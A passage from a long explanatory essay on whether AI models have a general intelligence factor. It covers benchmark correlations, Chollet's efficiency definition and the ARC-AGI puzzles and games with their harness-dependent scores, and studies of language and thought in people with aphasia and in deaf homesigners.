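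Much of the opposition follows from arithmetic, though. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so once that component is removed, a model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others, and the average correlation will be near −0.25 for any set of models. The paper's average was −0.24. Arithmetic doesn't determine which benchmarks pair together, but the pairings were unstable. The correlation between competition maths and graduate science fell from 0.92 among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 0.13 among models from the following months.

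In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of ability, using results from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred one in which each answer depends on both a general ability and an ability specific to the benchmark. General ability rose steeply with the number of weights in the model, but the specific abilities sometimes diverged. Models tuned to follow instructions were better at following them than their general ability would predict, and worse at a test of reasoning about stories. However, many of the models are lightly altered copies of a few base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

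Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size. Across 19 reasoning tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of weights. A standard analysis found one factor accounting for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and stretches out differences between scores close to 0% or close to 100%, found three factors accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version that stretched the scores and ignored size found almost the same three factors, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14%. The stretching therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, so the number of factors depends partly on how the analyst scales the scores.

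### Why a strong factor can appear without transfer

Models' scores in two subjects can rise together without any transfer between the subjects. A company might buy enough maths data every year to raise its models' maths scores by ten points, and enough legal data to raise their law scores by the same amount. Even if neither kind of data helps with the other subject, the maths and law scores of the company's five models will correlate perfectly after five years.

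Under what Epoch AI calls the "contingent" explanation of the general factor, scores in different domains rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each ability separately. Under the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves performance on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

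The problem is worse when models were released years apart, because they will rank the same way on nearly any test. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* corrected for this by subtracting each benchmark's average improvement over time. The first component still captured 77% of the variance, so progress over the years does not explain the whole factor. This does not establish the deep explanation, because a developer that spends more than its rivals on every domain will be ahead of the trend in every domain.

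Whether to control for model size is less clear. An analyst should do so if larger networks only have room for more separate skills, but if they learn more general procedures, controlling for size would remove the general ability the analyst is trying to measure.

Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight support for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on long coding tasks and its models are not exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' spending on specialised training data is stronger support, because they would have less reason to buy it if practice in one domain improved all the others. On the other side, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also build large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages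 as in common ones, though this is fairly near transfer, since programming languages have much in common. In August 2026 Epoch AI still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Existing models make this hard to test because the ones with the most maths training also tend to have the most training in everything else. An experimenter could avoid this problem by taking a hundred copies of one model, so that size, release date and pretraining are identical, and giving each copy a random amount of extra training in each of six domains. The amounts should be independent, so that a copy with a lot of maths training is no more likely than any other to have a lot of law training.

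If practice helps only its own domain, the scores should be uncorrelated across the hundred copies, apart from chance. If a general factor still appears, practice in some domains must be helping in others. Testing the copies in a seventh domain that none of them practiced would show whether the benefit extends beyond the training. Some copies should also practice on ordinary chat prompts, as an active control. The controlled transfer experiments of 2025 and 2026 are versions of this design with only a few domains and copies.

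Even this would show only what extra training does. To find out whether broad pretraining creates a general ability, the experimenter would have to train models from scratch on texts that leave out different subjects, which would cost far more.

Epoch AI suggests a cheaper test that uses existing models. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and check whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. A strong correlation would be hard to explain if developers had improved each ability separately. But the training text is mostly secret, so outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual.

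### Abilities that rise together can still be far apart

A correlation between two tests doesn't measure the difference in their average scores. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on pictures than on algebra, the two tests would correlate perfectly, but every model would still be much worse at pictures than at algebra. Models can therefore show a strong general factor and still have strengths and weaknesses quite unlike a person's.

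*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested for such weaknesses with 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and they picked questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered wrongly.

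The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which required a model to be right on all sixteen tries (four at each of the four variants), the same models averaged 86%. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions, which a model may get wrong every time. Models from different companies often fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant.

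Individual people answered 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly, which is below the best models, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly, so these figures don't show that people are more reliable. Comparing which questions people and models find hard is more informative. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so the types people found easier tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and were much better at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models were weak. Selecting questions that had tripped models may have exaggerated this contrast.

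An AI model classified about 73% of the models' wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second model classified 72% that way. Longer reasoning raised the consistent success of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily.

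Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. But models did worse on simple psychological tests when the material came as pictures. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen empty ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. People showed no significant difference between text and pictures, but only eleven were tested.

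Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles but score close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models have done the reverse. The single scale that suits the models therefore can't rank both people and models correctly on both tests.

Success is also uneven within a single line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much its coding agents speed up the company's own AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second job may simply be harder, so it is hard to know how much of that gap is peculiar to machines without success rates for people on the same tasks.

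Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

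## Learning unfamiliar tasks with little experience

Most benchmarks that show a general factor cover subjects that AI models have trained on heavily, such as maths and programming. But people often have to manage with very little practice. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a test of that ability, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Language models did badly on it for five years. By December 2026 the best of them scored above 95% on all three versions, at least with the right supporting software, and the debate had shifted to whether they were learning the tasks on the spot or had trained for this kind of puzzle.

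### Why Chollet measures efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. They can write the rules of good play into a chess program, for example, or have it play millions of games against itself, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. A keen amateur would lose every game to the fully trained AlphaZero, but would almost certainly win if each had practiced only a hundred games.

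He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, for one task:

intelligence = (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level the learner reaches. Priors are what it knew about the task before it started, measured as a share of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Irrelevant data and repetition of what the learner has already absorbed don't count as experience. But if a slow learner needs to see the same thing ten times, all ten count.

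Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the solution has to differ from the simplest program that would have done perfectly on the practice examples. Chollet gives a small example in which a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the next number, −0.1, is also labelled "true". A learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got this right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75.

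Suppose two learners both reach a skill of 1 on a task with difficulty 0.6, and both start with a tenth of the solution. The quick learner needs 0.2 units of experience, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The slow learner needs 1.1 units, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. They would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. The full definition averages this score over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the ones that matter more.

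Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. A good test should give all test-takers the same starting knowledge, allow little practice, and use tasks that neither the machine nor its developers have seen. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that quick learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to it.

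### Core knowledge and the grid puzzles

Chollet based the starting knowledge for his ARC test on core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that babies are born with a few assumptions about the world. He calls these assumptions core knowledge priors. They are that objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another only by touching; that some objects are agents that pursue goals; that small numbers of things can be compared and added; and that space has distances, insides and outsides. ARC puzzles are meant to require no other knowledge, so they contain no words, arrows or pictures of things such as cats.

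This makes the comparison fairer, though not completely fair. An adult who takes the test has had decades of practice at spotting patterns, and many adults have played a lot of video games, so the test compares an experienced person with a trained machine.

Each puzzle in the original set shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, and then an input with no output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid, getting its size and every cell correct. In the first pair of an invented example, the input contains three coloured shapes, the biggest of which is red and on the left, and the output is a small grid containing only the red shape. The rule could be "copy the red shape", "copy the leftmost shape" or "copy the biggest shape". In the second pair, the output is a green shape, although the input also contains a smaller red one, so the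 rule isn't about red. In the third pair, the output is a blue shape from the right-hand side, which leaves "copy the biggest shape". The biggest shape in the test input is yellow and at the bottom, so the answer is that shape in a grid just large enough to hold it.

A person works out the puzzle's rule in seconds, using ideas about objects and size. Memorising the answers to a thousand other puzzles doesn't directly help a program, because each puzzle has its own rule.

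### A game with no instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop to run the tests, replaced the grid puzzles with games in 2026. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and a model is told, in effect, only that it is playing a game and should win.

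Suppose the screen shows a blue square among grey walls, an orange patch in one corner and an orange bar across a gap. The player presses a key and the blue square moves up, so the keys probably control the square. Moving it into the bar does nothing, but moving it onto the patch turns it orange. It then passes through the bar and the level ends, so the goal must have been to reach the other side. The next level has two bars of different colours. A player who understood the rule can plan a route at once, but one who got through by luck has to experiment again.

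This invented game is simple, but it requires the four abilities the foundation wanted to test: exploring, building a model of how things work, choosing a goal, and planning. To keep the real games different from one another, the designers judged two games too alike if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with people:

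level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, it scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. A machine that beats the human figure can earn a small bonus on that level, but its total for a game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, because each level is weighted by its number. In a game with five levels, a machine that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%.

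Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people would score about 8%, but a model that played as well as people until it got stuck early in most games might get the same score.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this threshold. The number of human actions for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who gave up. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

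### Scores from 2020 to December 2026

The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden ones with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, until then a prominent sceptic about language models, said o3 had shown an ability to adapt to new tasks that no GPT model had shown before.

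ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. o3 scored about 3%, against 60% for an average person (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). In that year's competition, which limits entrants' computing, the best score was 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The big commercial models improved faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's table of results.

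By then the games had replaced the puzzles as the hard test. When ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic still scored below 1% when the foundation studied 160 of their games that spring. In July GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this score scandalous for a model that was refuting mathematical conjectures.

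Then, on 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The 62.7% is also impressive because it is well above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, even though that estimate was for the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones Astra played.

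OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, so the like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI also revised several figures around the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that a draft for journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, while the live page gave 99.99%. OpenAI seems to have switched to the better run, since the foundation's table shows that Astra, with the memory-preserving harness, scored 98.6% at its maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one.

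The foundation released the results of its 2026 competitions on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's best score. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but its $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. These entries run offline on modest hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the big commercial models. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first commercial model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

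### Why memory between moves changed the score

OpenAI had found the problem in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults in the foundation's harness. The model reasoned privately before each move, but the harness discarded that reasoning afterwards, so the model could see only its past moves and some short notes. In the invented game, it might work out on move 12 that the orange patch changes the square's colour, then have to work it out again on move 13.

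The harness also deleted the oldest part of the model's history once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 screens. In a long game, the model would lose its history of the early levels, which the designers had made easy in order to teach the basic rules.

OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer had to reinterpret the game at every move.

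The harness that took Astra to 99.9% works in a similar way, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from preserved reasoning. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% in that harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so summaries and a longer record may account for much of the improvement.

Other companies' models also gain from such a harness, but by different amounts. The figures below come from ARC Prize and Faisal. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is from the foundation's table, which does not name the harness. But the table's figures for the other three models match their memory-preserving runs.

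| Model | Standard harness | Memory-preserving harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude leads by eleven points with the standard harness but comes third with the other. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write, so a model that writes better notes loses less when its reasoning disappears. Writing good notes is a real skill, but it is different from working out the rules of a game.

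### Whether the harness is part of the learner

The foundation at first refused to count scores from special harnesses, because a person who has seen the games can put advice into the software, and the score then measures that person's intelligence as well as the machine's. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

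Excluding memory is harder to justify. In Chollet's framework, a learner consists of a state, a way of producing behaviour from it, and a way of updating it after each piece of feedback. A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so the only state it can update is the text and stored reasoning that the harness preserves. A harness that deletes this material removes part of the learner, much as a drug that stopped people forming memories would ruin their scores without showing that they lacked intelligence. OpenAI adds that the two settings are not specific to ARC-AGI-3 and that its own products use them.

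TNW objects that the 99.9% result came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. That difference matters to buyers, though any developer can switch on the same settings. The assembled system is the right thing to test when the question is whether a machine can learn new tasks. It should include general-purpose memory but no advice about the games.

Some harnesses fall in between. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude models reached 99% on the public games without any change to their weights. Writing and testing a program is a general method that scientists also use. But the designers could see the public games too, and when a game's first score was low, they ran it again with a stronger model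 or more reasoning effort and kept the better result. A fairer test would fix the harness before anyone involved had seen a game, then run it on both the games and unrelated tasks.

### Learning on the spot or practising beforehand

Sceptics attribute the rising scores to training on similar puzzles, a problem Chollet warned about in 2019. A developer asks a model to invent thousands of ARC-like puzzles, has it attempt them, checks the answers by program and trains it on the successful reasoning. With enough of these puzzles, a hidden test puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, by accident or design. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of the colours, such as 3 for green, although nobody had told it the numbering or mentioned ARC.

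Small specialised systems also show that a machine can do fairly well on ARC puzzles without wide competence. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program that searches for short rules without a neural network, with the help of hand-written detectors based on core knowledge. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. These are respectable results for so little data or computing, which is what Chollet wanted to reward, but neither system could do an unrelated task such as bookkeeping.

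Skill at the grids of ARC-AGI-2 doesn't guarantee skill at the games of ARC-AGI-3 either. In the foundation's table, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Practice at one kind of puzzle seems not to have transferred to the other. The gap may partly be a memory problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap and played much better once it had access to its earlier reasoning.

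The games give better evidence of learning. The foundation keeps the test games secret and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. A model that already had the solutions wouldn't need a memory of what it had tried ten moves earlier, so the large effect of memory suggests that the models gather information as they play. Astra's records also suggest this, since it wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation it invented and used the notation to track the game and plan.

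*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system whose process outsiders can follow more easily. It runs on an open model, and each agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Frieder did not train the weights on the test games, and the best version scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. However, one of the selected submissions used weights trained by reinforcement learning, so practice at being this kind of agent may have contributed.

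Both explanations are probably partly right. The best models learn the rules of a particular hidden game while playing it, in about as many moves as a person needs. But their training data is secret, and they may have practised on thousands of similar games since March. In terms of Chollet's formula, the test measures skill and keeps the tasks new, but we don't know whether the priors in the denominator are small or enormous.

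The most informative scores come from models finished before a new kind of test appears. Such models have done poorly, with o3 scoring 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and the first four models on ARC-AGI-3 all scoring 0.5% or less. But the ARC-AGI-3 tests used a harness without proper memory, so the scores understate what those models could do. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. If the models of late 2026 did well on it immediately, with ordinary memory and no special preparation, that would be much stronger evidence of general learning than another year of rising scores.

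### What the tests leave out

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like these may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. One remedy, from Chollet's 2019 paper, is to check how well a benchmark predicts success at a range of real tasks. Astra's launch provided a rough check, and the result was not encouraging. The standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra, while the score on Artificial Analysis's broad index of other benchmarks barely moved, from 60.9 to 61.2. Astra did improve a lot at some other things, including computer use and certain science tasks. So ARC-AGI-3 may measure an ability that the index misses, or one that matters less outside games than its designers hoped.

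The scoring also counts moves but ignores most other resources, including the thinking between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set. The foundation's testers cost about $20 a game and typically took seven or eight minutes. Chollet's paper mentions efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as reasonable alternatives to efficiency in information. People would still be far ahead on several of these.

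The games wait for the player, so they don't test quick reactions, and a mistake means losing a few moves or restarting a level. They involve no conversation, no teacher to imitate and no physical objects to handle. Each game is also separate, so a model gets no credit for remembering next month what it learned today, as a nurse learning to keep accounts must. Core knowledge is a sensible basis for a fair test, but it excludes nearly everything people learn from one another, which most adults rely on heavily when they start something new. The foundation has said that ARC-AGI-4 will address another omission, the ability to come up with new ideas rather than find rules that a designer has hidden.

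## Language as a means of general thought

The ARC puzzles contain no words, but a person solving one may still think in words, such as "the biggest shape, not the red one". Many philosophers and psychologists have suspected that language is what makes human thinking so general. If they are right, language models may already have the most important ingredient of that generality, even if they lack others.

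### How language could make thinking general

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that an animal's mind contains separate systems for different kinds of information, such as the shape of a place and the colours of things in it. A language has words for both, and its grammar lets a speaker combine them freely, as in "left of the blue wall". In *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) argue that language therefore lets people combine facts that a rat can only use separately.

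The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky emphasised the role of language in self-control. In the 1930s he noticed that young children talk aloud to themselves while they work, and talk more when the task gets harder. He thought this speech later becomes silent and helps people direct their own thinking. For example, a nurse doing accounts for the first time might tell herself to check the dates before adding anything up.

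Language also supplies symbols for things that are hard to think about without them. A word like "seventeen" names an exact quantity that nobody can recognise at a glance. Verbs like "think" let a speaker describe a mistaken belief, since "Ana thinks the keys are in the drawer" can be true even when the keys are somewhere else.

According to the constitutive claim, reasoning consists partly of using language, so adults who lose their language should lose the ability to reason. According to the acquisition claim, language is needed only for learning to reason, so those adults could still reason well, but people who never had a language could not.

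### People who have lost their language

A stroke can destroy much of a person's language, a condition called aphasia. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia, especially in grammar. In one test, the men heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man. They got 49, 32 and 38 out of 100 right, where guessing would get 50.

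Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 is not 13 − 59. The same three men got 40, 35 and 37 right out of 40 subtractions, half of which had the larger number second. They also solved 45, 52 and 43 of 64 problems with brackets. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6, but the men made only seven such errors in total.

Two of the men also had trouble with number words, so they were probably not translating the sums into sentences. But all three could read digits and write down intermediate steps, so they still had symbols to think with even though they had lost most of their grammar.

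These men are not typical. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* cites a wide body of research showing that many people with aphasia have serious difficulty with numbers. Language and calculation could still be separate abilities, because one stroke can damage neighbouring parts of the brain. *Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* raises the possibility that such patients' brains have reorganised. If so, the men are a poor guide to how healthy people calculate, but they still calculate without a working grammar. The more important limitation is that all three learned arithmetic before they lost their language, and one had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training. Varley and colleagues accept that words and grammar may help children learn about number.

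Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) report in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that some patients with severe aphasia can reason about causes, solve logic problems and work out what someone else believes. They also cite brain-scan studies, in which researchers first locate a person's language areas by finding where sentences cause more activity than a similar-looking control, such as lists of nonsense words. The researchers then scan the person doing other tasks. The language areas respond to speech, writing and signing, but are largely inactive during arithmetic, logic and the reading of computer code, which activate other areas.

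A task can activate the brain's language areas without needing language. In one experiment that Fedorenko and colleagues cite, pictures of events activated these areas in healthy people, but people with aphasia understood the pictures just as well. Conversely, some people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language.

### Whether language is mainly for communication

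Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language serves communication more than thought, and find support for this in the design of languages. Listeners find a sentence easier to follow when related words, such as a verb and its object, are close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between related words add up to 13. Putting the same sentence in a word order that languages rarely use would raise the total to 22.

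They also answer the linguist Noam Chomsky, who took ambiguity as a sign that language is mainly for thought. They reply that ambiguity helps communication because speakers can reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. Ambiguity would be odd in a medium of thought, since people's own thoughts don't seem ambiguous to them.

This is good evidence that communication shaped language, but something shaped for one purpose can be useful for another. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull rejects the idea that language is "for" anything and argues that it creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. If so, people with severe aphasia should be unable to have some of those thoughts. Fedorenko and colleagues allow that researchers may yet find a thinking task these patients cannot do, but none has been found so far.

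### Finding the keys in a room with a blue wall

The best-known experiment supporting Spelke's idea builds on a 1986 study in which Ken Cheng let rats find food in one corner of a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them and put them back. Each corner of a rectangle matches the one diagonally opposite. For example, both might have a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. The rats searched the correct corner and the opposite one about equally, even though the two differed in smell and wall brightness. Toddlers did the same in a small room with one blue wall, while adults used the blue wall to pick the correct corner.

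Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tested whether adults need language to do this. They hid a set of keys in a corner while each of 16 students watched, then had the student turn round at least ten times with closed eyes. In one condition, the students also had to repeat a recorded newspaper article as they heard it, which occupied their capacity for language. When repeating the article, they divided their choices between the correct corner and its twin, like the rats. Copying a clapped rhythm, which was at least as demanding, did not have this effect. In later experiments, students who were repeating speech could remember the colour and the shape separately but failed to combine them.

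The effect was not robust. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the experiment with 19 students and the same vague instructions, which told them only to notice something that was going to happen. While repeating speech, they still chose the correct corner about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from relying on shape alone. Another 19 students were told beforehand that they would have to find a hidden object, and had a practice trial. For them, repeating speech made no significant difference. Picturing a block letter and classifying its corners interfered more than repeating speech did, so the original task may have disrupted spatial thinking as well as language.

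Chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys can also combine shape with colour or landmarks, and so can toddlers in a larger room. Hermer-Vazquez and others have suggested that the animals succeeded because they had a lot of training. If training can replace language, then language makes it faster to combine the information but is not necessary for it.

### People who grew up without a language

Some deaf people in Nicaragua grew up in hearing families who don't sign, and they have never had access to a sign language. Researchers call them homesigners because they communicate with gestures they invented themselves. They are a better test of the acquisition claim than people with aphasia, who had used language for decades before their injuries.

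In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied four homesigners in their twenties who had jobs and handled money competently. When they had to put out as many objects as they had been shown, they were right 93% of the time for one to three objects but only 33% of the time for larger sets. Neither lack of schooling nor deafness explains the difference, because on the larger sets hearing Nicaraguans who had never gone to school scored 91% and deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%.

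The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact number. An experimenter put objects in a box, held up that many fingers, and then either changed the number of objects or just stirred them. The homesigners nearly always repeated the original number of fingers after stirring, but never after a change in number. They seem to have lacked a reliable way to find the new number, which a memorised list of counting words provides. But that list may not be essential, since Columbia University reports that some Nicaraguan adults without one can judge large sets exactly in certain situations.

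The results on understanding other people's minds are more striking but harder to interpret. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) showed participants a matchbox that turned out to contain a key, then asked them to predict whether a newcomer would match the closed box with a candle or a padlock. Anyone who understands that the newcomer will expect matches should say the candle. None of the four adult homesigners did, and none passed a similar test with fake biscuits, although they could work out what another person saw from a different position.

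However, only three of eight unschooled Spanish speakers passed the matchbox test, even though all eight had heard a full language since birth. The Transmitter notes that success on false-belief tests also depends on factors such as birth order and the ability to hold back an obvious answer. The homesigners may therefore have some idea of what other people think, despite failing the test.

*Language promotes false-belief understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) provides better evidence that language makes a difference. For two years, the researchers followed users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children began to create in the 1970s. Those whose language developed during that time also improved at understanding false beliefs. In the studies of deaf children in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, vocabulary and understanding of embedded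 sentences predicted success on false-belief tests, even those that used very few words.

Language probably helps people learn about false beliefs, although people with aphasia can still reason about them after losing language. Conversation may help partly because it gives people information about what others think. Fedorenko and colleagues report that deaf people deprived of language can learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. This counts against the broad claim that people need language to acquire the ability to reason. But homesigners, deaf people who create their own gestures to communicate, are an imperfect test of whether people can think without language, because their gestures have some of its structure.

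According to Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, four deaf-blind students who entered Moscow State University had all learned to speak before becoming deaf-blind, and each still had some sight or hearing. The famous claim by Soviet propagandists that these students started out with no language or conscious thought, and that language built their minds from nothing, was therefore false.

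### What a machine can learn from predicting text

Efimov and colleagues argue that AI researchers have relied too heavily on language since Alan Turing proposed judging machines by conversation. They would call a machine general only if it could also handle non-verbal and physical tasks. But a machine that learns from language also learns about other things, such as arithmetic. For example, in the sentence "The baker made 412 rolls, sold 275 and had 137 left," a network that has learned only grammar can predict that a number follows "had". If it assigns equal probability to 400 numbers, the probability of 137 is 1/400, and the network's error, −log *p*, is about 6.0. A network that can subtract might give 137 a probability of 0.9, for an error of about 0.1.

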